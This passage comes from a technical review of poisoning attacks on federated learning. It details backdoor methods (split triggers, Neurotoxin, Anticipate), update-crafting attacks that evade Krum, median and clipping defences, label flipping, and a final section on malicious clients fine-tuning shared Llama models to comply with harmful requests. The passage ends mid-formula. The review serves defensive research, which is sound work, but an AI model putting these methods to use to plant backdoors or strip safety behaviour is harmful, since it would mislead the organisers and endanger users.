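The digit task nearly repeats Sun and colleagues' experiment, with the same number of clients, the same 30 per round and the same backdoor, which makes the model confuse 7 with 1. In the tests against defences, the attacker took part once every ten rounds, which matches the earlier share of 0.33%. The backdoor still succeeded under a clipping limit of 2, lower than the 3 that had worked as a defence before, although the networks differ and the two limits are not strictly comparable.

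The difference comes from the honest clients' data. When the attacker targets ordinary 7s, many honest clients have similar ones with the right label, so their training counteracts the attack. No honest client has a 7 written by a nineteenth-century Swedish priest. If the model starts classifying such a 7 as a 1, no honest client's loss rises, so their training doesn't correct the error. *FL-WBC* later described the same effect as a change to the model's parameters in directions where the honest clients' loss has no curvature.

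Clipping slows the attack but does not reverse its effect when honest clients provide no correction. If the honest clients send 0 instead of +0.2 for the parameter the attacker targets, a malicious update clipped at 0.5 moves the average across ten clients by only −0.05. But the change stays, and after 20 such rounds the parameter has moved by −1. The delay could still give a large system real protection. With 1,000 clients per round, the attacker would need to appear 2,000 times to move the parameter as far.

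Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack. In the first and weakest, the malicious client only adds rare, mislabelled examples to its data and trains normally. In the second, it uses projected gradient descent to keep its update small, and in the third it also scales the result. The second version got past clipping, Krum and the other robust rules tested. The third got past the same rules except Krum, against which the researchers did not test it because scaling is pointless there. The weakest version got past clipping by building up the backdoor over many rounds, but Krum stopped it.

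The attack needed careful tuning to succeed against Krum. On CIFAR-10, Krum and similar rules rejected updates of length 2, so the researchers used shorter updates and kept reducing their length as training went on. An attacker on a live system might not be able to test different lengths first.

The attack also weakened when honest clients held some of the rare inputs with correct labels, although it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. An organiser could therefore add correctly labelled examples to the training data, but would first have to guess which of the many possible rare inputs the attacker is targeting. Enough noise also stopped the backdoor, but it reduced overall accuracy and reduced accuracy on Southwest planes even more.

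Rejecting unusual updates is unfair to clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave one honest client 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the attacker out but also excluded this client, and the global model was poor at recognising WOW planes.

Despite their opposing titles, the two papers are compatible. Sun and colleagues showed that clipping can protect inputs that honest clients regularly label correctly. Wang and colleagues showed that it can fail for inputs that honest clients rarely see. Attacks on such rare inputs affect few users, but those users may all belong to one small group, such as people who wear a particular traditional dress.

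### Splitting the trigger among several clients

Some defences assume that malicious clients' updates will be far from the others or resemble one another. In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) get around both assumptions by dividing the trigger among the malicious clients. If the trigger is a pattern of four small bars in the corner of an image, each of four malicious clients trains with only one bar. At test time, the attacker shows the model all four together.

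The full pattern worked better than any of its parts, although no client had trained on it. On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, the split backdoor still succeeded 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a backdoor planted by one client using the whole trigger. The researchers matched the number of altered pixels, but the four clients sent their scaled updates in four different rounds, while the single attacker sent one. Some of the added durability may therefore come from the extra updates.

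Xie and colleagues report that the split attack also evades two robust rules. One replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The other, FoolsGold, gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike. In these tests all the malicious clients took part in every round, so on MNIST they were four of the ten participants. The results are evidence against the two rules in a small group with several colluding clients. They do not rebut the case for clipping, because the 89% result relied on scaling updates by 100. *DBA-DFL* (2025) studies *DBA*'s method in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models directly instead of through a server.

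How well a split trigger works also depends on the clients' data. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) used Xie and colleagues' method while varying how many classes of data each client held. Their heterogeneity index is 1 − (c − 1)/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes in the dataset and c is the most that any client may hold. With ten classes and at most two per client, the index is about 0.89. As the index rose, the typical attack success rate fell and results varied more between runs, even though half the clients in each round were malicious.

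The attacker could regain much of what it had lost by concentrating its poisoned examples in the last batches of a client's local training. This worked much better than spreading them evenly, presumably because less training on clean examples followed. Zawad and colleagues also found that the mix of classes in the malicious clients' data often mattered more than the number of malicious clients. The proportions of malicious clients in other papers are therefore poor guides to how many an attacker would need when the data is distributed differently.

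### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

*Neurotoxin*, by Zhengming Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), challenges the assumption that an organiser can let a backdoor in and rely on later honest training to remove it. (This is a different group from the one that wrote the *SoK* benchmark.) The paper starts from the premise that a small number of parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. A backdoor stored in those parameters soon disappears, because honest clients keep changing them.

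The malicious client identifies the few per cent of parameters that changed most in the global model during the previous round. During training, it sets its changes to those parameters to zero, which forces the backdoor into parameters that honest clients seldom update. This adds one line of code to an existing attack. The approach resembles Wang and colleagues' use of rare inputs, but it relies on rarely updated parameters, so the trigger can be common.

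Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan by how long its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. In next-word prediction on Reddit, with triggers such as "People in Athens are", an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and the Neurotoxin version lasted 67. The server clipped updates throughout, at the tightest limit that did not interfere with training. The attacker contributed about 0.2% of all updates in this task, but each round had ten clients, so it supplied a tenth of the updates in every round it joined.

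Neurotoxin uses the previous round's change to the model to identify the parameters that other clients update most, but a client that rarely takes part has not seen that change. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) tested Neurotoxin with an attacker that appeared in random rounds and estimated these parameters from its own data. The backdoor still lasted longer than an ordinary one, but took longer to establish.

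Their own attack, Anticipate, simulates what will happen after the malicious client sends its update. The client imitates several rounds of honest training and averaging, using its own data in place of other people's. It then adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works at the end of the simulation. Sun and colleagues had left open this kind of planning over several rounds.

The main tests used norm clipping and spread the attacker's appearances at random over the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. On non-IID CIFAR-10, with 100 appearances, the average success rate after the last attack was 74%, compared with 48% for the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. For the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious", with 50 appearances, the rates were 31% and 11%. On Sentiment140, where the trigger was rare tweets about Lanthimos, the rates were closer, at 30% and 27%.

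Wen and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 attack as 100 malicious updates among 20,000, or 0.5%. During the 500 rounds when the attacker was active, however, its share was 2%, between the two shares that Sun and colleagues tested. The experiment shows that clipping alone can fail when the attacker has a 2% share, whether the trigger is a phrase made of everyday words or a pattern added to images. This is not evidence that an attacker with a handful of phones among millions could defeat clipping.

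Wen and colleagues still consider clipping necessary, because without it an attacker can replace the model. They recommend adding other defences and report that Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best) and the median all mitigate their attack, Anticipate. However, these rules don't work with secure aggregation, and in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests the median cut word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attacker present. Anticipate was built to beat clipping alone, so its failure against Krum is weak evidence that Krum would stop an attacker who prepares for it, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did.

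## Attacks that lower accuracy despite robust aggregation

The attacks in this section are all untargeted. An attacker can get past Krum, the median or the trimmed mean by tailoring malicious updates to that rule. Krum measures how far each update lies from its neighbours, while the median and the trimmed mean rank the values clients send for each parameter. Because honest clients' updates also differ, none of these rules can distinguish a harmful deviation from an ordinary one of the same size.

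### Small shifts within the honest spread

Suppose nine honest clients send 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 for one parameter. The mean and the median are both 1.0, and the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean, is 0.5. Two attackers join and both send 0.4, which is closer to the mean than the 0.2 sent by one honest client. The mean falls to 0.89, the median to 0.85, and the trimmed mean, which drops two values at each end, to 0.84. Krum, set to tolerate two attackers, picks 0.7.

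If the honest updates keep the same spread for 100 rounds, the median moves the parameter by 85 instead of 100. Early in training, this only slows progress. Near the end, honest updates average about zero but still differ from one another. Subtracting 1 from every number in the example gives a median of −0.15, so the parameter drifts away from its best value. As it drifts, the average honest update rises, and the drift stops when that average reaches 0.15. This limits the damage to one parameter, but an attacker can hold many parameters away from their best values at once.

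Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on such shifts. For each parameter j, every malicious client sends

μⱼ + zσⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and z sets the size of the shift. The attacker wants the largest z that still leaves enough honest clients farther out. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, two such honest clients give the attackers' side a majority of 26, and the attackers' value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues look up the point on the normal curve with 2/50 of values beyond it, which gives a z of 1.75. This is optimistic, because only 26 clients are honest and on average just one of them lies that far out. The formula that Zhang and colleagues give in *SoK* divides by the number of honest clients instead, which makes z about 1.4.

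The attackers don't need to see honest clients' updates or know the aggregation rule. Baruch and colleagues assume IID data, so the attackers can estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates from what their own clients would have sent.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the 51 clients were malicious and z was 1. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 52% under Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly and then applies a kind of trimmed mean. These must be relative falls, because the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell least under plain averaging, by 28%, because averaging diluted the attackers' shift with every honest client's update. The attacker could also have one client send a huge update in case the server averages, so this result doesn't show that averaging is safer.

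Harder tasks are more vulnerable to these attacks. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every client's parameters by 1.5 standard deviations, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 77.8% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to greater disagreement between clients on the harder task, which gives the attacker more room to alter the model.

### Why honest disagreement gives cover

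An idealised example with many parameters shows how attackers can do harm without standing out. Suppose 80 of 100 clients are honest, and each deviates from the honest average by a length of 1 in its own random direction. These deviations largely cancel, so their sum has a length of about 9, the square root of 80. If the 20 attackers also deviate by 1 but all in the same direction, their deviations add up to 20. A server can't identify the attackers from each update's distance to the honest average alone, because all 100 distances are equal.

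Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr turned this cover into an explicit limit in 2021 with two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum. In both, the malicious update is

∇ᵇ + γ∇ᵖ

where ∇ᵇ is the average of the honest updates, ∇ᵖ is a harmful direction, such as the opposite of ∇ᵇ, and γ is the distance to move. The attacker searches for the largest γ that meets a condition. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, its squared distances to all the honest updates may add up to no more than the largest such total for an honest update. In the one-parameter example, both conditions let the attackers go as low as 0.2, the lowest honest value.

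Neither Min-Max nor Min-Sum depends on the aggregation rule. The attackers need honest updates to calculate the limit, but they can use the ones their own clients would have sent without the attack. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ran both attacks this way on MNIST, with 20 malicious clients among 100. Against median aggregation, Min-Max reduced accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and Min-Sum by 12.5.

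Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise in *EnCAgg*. They observe that malicious updates generally differ more from honest updates than honest updates differ from each other, and that malicious updates resemble one another. The second observation fits the example above, where no single attacker stands out but all 20 share a direction. To find such patterns, their defence projects the updates onto the two directions of greatest variation. However, honest clients with similar data may also share a direction, and the defence requires the server to know in advance that at least two clients are honest.

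### A small error in the wrong direction

The proofs for the median and Krum limit the distance between the combined update and the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that this limit does not ensure the model moves in the right direction. If the honest average is 10 and the error is at most 1, the model still moves the right way. Near the end of training, the honest average may be only 0.1, and an error of 1 could make the combined update −0.9, which moves the model the wrong way.

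The test for whether training is moving in the right direction is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. A negative inner product between the average of the honest updates and the combined update means training is, on the whole, going backwards. To cause this, every malicious client sends −ε times the honest average, where ε is a positive number chosen to suit the aggregation rule.

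ε should be large against the median and small against Krum. Xie and colleagues give an example for the median in which honest clients send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median becomes −0.1. In an example for Krum, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Because the attackers' identical updates count as one another's near neighbours, each attacker scores 0.0244, lower than the best honest client's 0.0304, and Krum picks −0.1.

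This explains why Krum had done well in its inventors' earlier tests. The attackers in those tests also sent updates pointing opposite to the honest direction, but made them so large that Krum rejected them.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and IID data, the median failed against 12 attackers, and training stalled even when they sent only zeros. Krum failed against 11 attackers using a small ε but withstood a large one. Attackers made up 48% and 44% of the clients, close to the most these rules are meant to tolerate. They also knew every honest update, a much stronger assumption than Baruch and colleagues made.

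*A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* have the same structure as Min-Max. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as an estimate of the honest average plus a multiple of a harmful direction. In *A Little Is Enough*, that direction is the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. In *Fall of Empires*, it is the negative of the average, so with a multiple of 1.1 the attackers send −0.1 times the average.

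### Optimising against a known rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, let the attacker use the rule itself to calculate the most harmful update. In each round, the attacker maximises

sᵀ(w − w′)

Here w is the global model the rule would produce without the attack, and w′ is the one it produces under attack. The vector s contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen without the attack and −1 for each that would have fallen. The expression is therefore large when the attack moves many parameters far in the opposite direction.

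Against Krum, one malicious client submits the previous global model with every parameter shifted by λ, opposite to the direction honest training would move it. The other malicious clients send near-copies so that this model has close neighbours, which Krum's selection rule favours. The attacker starts with a large λ, runs Krum on its own machine and halves λ until Krum picks the malicious model.

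Against the trimmed mean and the median, the best attack is simpler. If a parameter would have risen without the attack, all malicious clients send values below the lowest honest one. In the example with nine honest clients, any two values below 0.2 reduce the trimmed mean to 0.81, compared with 0.84 when the attackers sent 0.4. The median stays at 0.85 because it depends only on how many values lie on each side. An attacker that can't see the honest values estimates their mean and standard deviation from its own clients and sends values three to four standard deviations from that mean.

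Fang and colleagues tested the attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and moderately non-IID data. The server was given the exact number of attackers, which favours the defence. The table gives the share of test examples that the trained neural networks got wrong. CH-MNIST contains microscope images of tissue from patients with bowel cancer.

| Data and rule | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
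|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |

An error rate of 90% on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, is no better than guessing. Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker little against Krum. It helped more against the trimmed mean on MNIST, especially for logistic regression, a simpler model, where it raised the error rate from 23% to 52%. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule has to assume one, and Fang and colleagues report that success then varies with the combination of the assumed rule and the one actually used.

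### Copying an honest client

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes the mimic attack, in which all malicious clients pick the same honest client i* and send copies of its update, xᵢ*, so none of the updates is false. The attackers must therefore be able to see that client's update before the round ends.

Copying a client's value does harm only with non-IID data. Suppose the client that sent 0.2 has unusual data and sends a low value in every round. Two copies pull the median down to 0.85 each time, as the invented value of 0.4 did. With IID data, the same client might send 0.2 in one round and 1.5 in the next, so the copies' effects would tend to cancel over time.

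According to the 2020 paper, the mimic attack works even with a small share of malicious clients. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses its own rule for choosing whom to copy, which selects an honest outlier with many other honest updates around it. Mimic was often the most damaging of the five attacks it compares. A server could detect exact duplicates but could not identify the original. It could keep only one copy, though an attacker might prevent this by adding a little noise.

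### Attackers who never communicate

In most of these attacks, malicious clients pool their information and send matching updates. Mouri and colleagues consider this impractical across many devices, because the attacker would have to keep the devices in contact with one another or with a central controller, and that traffic could expose the attack. XFED is meant for malware that infects phones and acts independently on each one.

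Each malicious client first trains honestly, which gives it a model φᵇ. It then sends

φᵐ = φᵇ − μ φᵇ/‖φᵇ‖

where ‖φᵇ‖ is the length of φᵇ and μ is the distance to move. To choose μ, the client looks at how the global model changed in recent rounds, eight by default. For each parameter it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the changes from their median. The length of the resulting list of numbers is μ. The client needs only its own data and the global models that every client receives.

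In the paper's notation, φᵇ is the whole trained model, so the formula shrinks every parameter towards zero. The attackers can act together without exchanging messages because they all start from the same global model. Their models therefore remain similar, and they push in nearly the same direction.

The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on MNIST, with IID data and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was about 95% under every aggregation rule. SignGuard groups updates by their proportions of positive, negative and zero entries and keeps the largest group. FLTrust compares updates with one the server computes from trusted data.

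| Rule | XFED | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 85.2 | 5.0 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 12.7 | not tested | 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.2 | not tested | 7.4 |

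XFED clearly does great damage without coordination, but the claim that it outperforms existing attacks by wide margins in almost all cases is too strong. On this dataset, Fang and colleagues' attack does more damage against the median and the trimmed mean. SignGuard's collapse may also depend on whether the experiment checked the signs of whole models or of their differences from the previous global model. Shrinking a model leaves the signs of its parameters unchanged, so the first check would miss the attack, but the second might detect it.

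Mouri and colleagues also describe their work as the first to investigate non-collusive model poisoning, though in one place they restrict the claim to attacks on robust aggregation. Their definition requires that a malicious client produce its update without sharing information with other compromised clients or a central controller. The 2019 study by Bhagoji and colleagues meets this requirement, since its single attacker had nobody to collude with and could not see the other clients' updates. That attacker also succeeded against Krum and the median, so neither version of the claim holds.

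The 2019 study has one attacker with a targeted goal, whereas XFED has many attackers that lower accuracy in general. An older attack, sign flipping, already combined these two features. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in *SoK*, each malicious client reverses its own update and needs no information from anyone else. Robust rules can largely stop this crude attack. XFED's narrower contribution is a way for independent attackers to estimate how much they can alter their updates before a robust rule excludes them.

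### How much depends on numbers and knowledge

The experiments show that a robust rule can lose accuracy even when attackers stay below the share it is designed for, and that hiding honest updates from attackers gives limited protection. Baruch and colleagues' attackers used only their own clients' data, Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum was nearly as effective without the honest updates, and XFED does not use them. Only the mimic attack has to see a particular honest client's update, though *Fall of Empires* tested attackers who saw all the honest updates.

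The share of malicious clients is a more serious limit. If honest values follow a normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are many clients, the largest shift attackers can cause in the median is easy to calculate:

| Malicious share | Median after the attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.84 |
| 48% | 0.12 |

Attackers who control 48% of clients, close to the share in the *Fall of Empires* experiments, can cancel most of an honest update, while those who control 1% barely reduce it. Results with 20% or more malicious clients are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with a few devices in a large population can do.

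Some aggregation rules fail even when a smaller share of clients is malicious. Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 5% of clients was enough to reduce accuracy under Krum by a third on CIFAR-10. Mouri and colleagues used records of customer purchases to simulate 10,000 clients, with 100 per round, and found that the XFED attack lowered accuracy under SignGuard by 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious. Yet Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum for servers that have no trusted data and face less than 20% malicious clients. Two dishonest hospitals would make up 20% of a group of ten, while an attacker would need 200,000 phones to reach that share in a population of one million.

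## Data poisoning, from flipped labels to language-model fine-tuning

An attack that needs thousands of phones is easier to carry out if it doesn't require changing their software. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which each malicious client can change only the training data on its own device. The client cannot alter the training program, see other clients' data or influence how the server combines updates, and it doesn't need to know what kind of model it is helping to train.

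### What poisoned data can do to an update

The client's software still computes the update in the usual way, so the attacker can cause only updates that could result from training on some set of examples. Suppose a model gives a picture of an aeroplane a probability of 0.9 for "aeroplane" and 0.05 for "bird". Under the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is the label. The gradients for "aeroplane" and "bird" are therefore −0.1 and 0.05 with the true label, and 0.9 and −0.95 with the false label "bird". The false label makes the gradient for the aeroplane score nine times as large and reverses its sign.

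However, the gradient of the loss with respect to a score can't exceed 1 in size, whatever the label. A thousand copies of the picture don't change that limit, because the software averages the gradient over each batch. Extra copies can still add training steps, and can give the client more weight if the server weights clients by dataset size. The false label's gradient also shrinks as the model assigns that label more probability, while the opposing gradients from the honest clients' correctly labelled aeroplanes grow.

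Within these limits, the attacker can use crude examples. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, points out that poisoned examples in federated learning do not need plausible labels, because the server never sees the examples.

In terms of capability, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. An attacker who controls the software can send any update that a data poisoner could cause, by running the original program on poisoned data. It can also send updates that a data poisoner could not cause, as the earlier example of a gradient of 50 showed.

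Local differential privacy can widen this gap. Under this scheme, the client's software adds random noise before sending anything, so that the server can learn little about the client's data from one message. For any two datasets D and D′ and any set of messages S, the noisy program M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. One of the two datasets may as well be a poisoned one. If ε is 0.1, poisoning the data makes no message more than about 1.11 times as likely, although the same limit restricts what honest clients can teach the model.

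A model poisoner can skip M altogether and hide a large update among the honest clients' noisy ones. Suppose the program clips each update to a length of 1 and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each of 10,000 parameters. (Such noise satisfies a slightly looser version of the inequality.) The noise has a length of about 500, so the server has to accept updates that long. A model poisoner can send an update of that length in a single direction, while poisoned data still contribute at most a length of 1 before the noise is added.

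Altering data takes less access than stronger attacks do, so the stronger attacks aren't necessarily more likely. Tolpegin and colleagues suggest that an attacker might add its own devices, compromise other people's or bribe their owners. A bribed phone owner can mislabel photos without knowing any machine learning. Hardware that proved a client had run the right program would stop model poisoning but not data poisoning.

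A defence that works against every possible update also works against data poisoning. Good test results against boosted or invented updates are weaker evidence that a defence will stop data poisoning, because it may rely on oddities that ordinary training, even on poisoned data, doesn't produce.

### Flipping the labels of a whole class

In label flipping, malicious clients relabel all their examples of one class as another. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) traces the method to ordinary training on a single dataset.

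Tolpegin and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with the data divided at random among 50 clients. Five clients took part in each of 200 rounds, and the server averaged their models. They measured damage by recall, the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly. The table shows the relabelled class's average loss of recall over ten runs, in percentage points.

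| Malicious clients | Dogs labelled as cats | Trousers labelled as dresses | Shirts labelled as T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs are one of ten classes and the model also got more cats right by labelling more images "cat". With a hundred classes, failing on one would lower overall accuracy even less.

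The evidence that a small share of malicious clients is enough to do harm is weaker than the paper suggests. With one malicious client in 50, recall changed by no more than a percentage point in any of these columns. The figures for coats labelled as shirts are also inconsistent. With 10% of clients malicious, the loss is about 20 points in the text but about 10 in one of the tables.

A larger share of malicious clients partly explains why these attacks did damage when a thousand mislabelled copies of one sandal achieved nothing in the 2019 experiment. The heaviest losses here came with at least 30% of clients malicious, compared with one in ten in 2019. But Tolpegin and colleagues found some damage at 10% too. There, the experiments differ mainly in that the 2019 attacker needed one chosen picture to be misclassified, while label flipping succeeds if it causes more errors anywhere in the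 class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures of dogs, so a loss of 7.9 points means that about 79 more of them are misclassified, probably ones the model was already unsure about. An attacker who had chosen one dog in advance would most likely have failed. The 2019 client also kept its other sandals with their correct labels, which worked against the poisoned copies, whereas a label-flipping client has no correctly labelled examples of the attacked class left.

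The final model depended heavily on which clients took part in the last few rounds. Recall recovered quickly when malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, and it usually ended where it would have been without them. When they took part only after round 75, recall dropped in rounds with many malicious clients and rose again as soon as there were fewer. Recall on the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when the last round included a malicious client than when all its clients were honest. If five of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random for each round, the chance that at least one malicious client is in the last round is about 42%.

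An attacker may be able to raise the odds that its clients are selected. If the server selects only phones that are charging, as Gboard's does, the attacker can keep its phones plugged in during the day, when most honest users' phones are in use. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of being filled by a malicious client. Recall losses could then exceed 20 points with only 10% of all clients malicious. But at the upper end of that range, malicious clients made up most of each round, so the result is weak evidence of what a 10% share can do under random selection.

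Flipped labels also leave traces in clients' updates. Tolpegin and colleagues collected only the parameters that feed the score of the suspected class, over many rounds, and projected them onto their two directions of greatest variation. The malicious updates formed a separate cluster, even when only one client in 50 was malicious. But the clients' data were IID, and an honest client with unusual dog images might also land outside the main cluster. The method also does not work with secure aggregation.

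### Poison made by generative models

Newer attacks generate the poisoned examples to avoid leaving these traces. One earlier method, VagueGAN, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. GANs tend to produce images that are too alike, which makes the resulting updates too alike as well. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise and yields more varied results. The malicious clients run unmodified software and train on degraded images with unchanged labels, to lower the model's overall accuracy.

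The attack does modest damage on easy tasks. With IID data and 30 malicious clients among 100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.3% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% under plain label flipping. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 55.7% to 37.3%, compared with 46.7% under label flipping. According to the paper, its attack consistently does the most damage, but VagueGAN did more in several of the CIFAR-100 tests.

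PCDM's main claimed advantage is stealth, and in the paper's plots its updates are mixed in with the honest ones in both position and spread. The paper also claims that PCDM poses a substantial threat to every defence, but the results under robust aggregation are less clear. The next table comes from a larger network.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
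|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.3% | 84.7% | 66.0% | 55.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 82.8% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| SignGuard | 89.9% | 85.3% | 63.6% | 56.8% |
| LASA | 92.0% | 85.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by less than a point. But Multi-Krum was so inaccurate even without an attack that plain averaging did better under attack. An organiser facing only this attack would be wrong to switch from plain averaging to Multi-Krum. LASA, which filters updates layer by layer, gave the best results under attack on both datasets.

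*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN for a targeted attack on models that inspect factories and infrastructure, for example by telling rust from corrosion on power lines. When asked for one class, the generator learns to produce images that look like another, so the images are already mislabelled when they are generated. With eight malicious clients among 20, the attack success rate averaged 84% over three datasets, and overall accuracy fell by less than nine points. The success rate was 16 to 31 points higher than that of older attacks, although the abstract presents the 84% itself as the improvement. Against Krum and two other defences, the success rate averaged 67%.

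These large numbers come from a small test. The power-line dataset has only 146 test images, with 20 to 63 for each type of fault, so a single image can move the success rate by up to five points. *PoiCGAN* describes its attack as data poisoning, but it also allows the attacker to scale up its model updates, which is a form of model poisoning and requires control of the software. The main experiments did not use scaling.

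### Teaching a shared language model to comply

Data poisoning is especially relevant to language models, because a malicious client can do harm by training on fluent, well-formed text. Companies and other organisations that want a shared assistant can fine-tune an existing model together, on pairs of requests and good answers. Some of the pairs teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the experiments below, the clients do not retrain the whole model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix of parameters W₀ as it is and learns a small correction:

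W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 32 columns and A 32 rows. The clients send only B and A, which together contain about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious. The malicious clients ran the normal training program on examples in which a harmful request gets a compliant answer. Training took 100 rounds, with three clients in each. The researchers then gave the model a standard list of harmful requests and scored its answers both by checking for set phrases and by having a language model judge whether each answer was safe. They measured helpfulness with a separate test, scored out of ten.

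| Training | Safe by phrases | Safe by judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Averaging, attacked | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Median, attacked | 48.7% | 23.9% | 3.88 |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 46.0% | 26.4% | 4.20 |
| Krum, attacked | 55.4% | 27.9% | 4.16 |
| Attacked, repaired with existing examples | 68.7% | 44.2% | 4.11 |
| Attacked, repaired with another model's examples | 77.3% | 84.2% | 4.23 |
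| Attacked, repaired with its own examples | 62.7% | 72.9% | 3.73 |

The attack more than halved the judge's safety score but barely changed helpfulness, so an organiser who tested only for useful answers would have missed it. With a different set of harmful examples, the safety score fell further, to 11.4%. This 54.8-point drop is the largest in the paper's main results, although the abstract gives a figure of 70%. The experiment started from pre-trained Llama2-7B, which has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so it mostly shows malicious clients preventing a model from learning to refuse.

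None of the six aggregation defences came close to restoring safety. The largest gains, up to 15 points on the phrase score and about 5 on the judge's score, exceeded the abstract's "at most 4%", but most gains were small and some defences made safety worse. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Both kinds of client teach the model to answer requests in detail, differing only in whether the requests are ordinary or harmful, so they change the parameters in similar ways. A comparison of the clients' updates in the last round showed no separate malicious group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

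Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found the same weakness in a newer model, Llama3.1-8B. The judged safety score fell from 75.8% to 20.8% when 20% of clients were malicious, and to 14.8% when 30% were. With 30% malicious, the best of seven aggregation defences, Multi-Krum, reached 20.6%. When the honest clients trained on a different collection of conversations, all seven scored lower than plain averaging.

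But they also found that malicious updates can be told apart. Before training starts, the server collects examples of honest and malicious LoRA updates and fits a simple classifier to them. For an update with features x, taken from the B matrices in the model's first layer, the classifier computes

s = σ(aᵀx + c)

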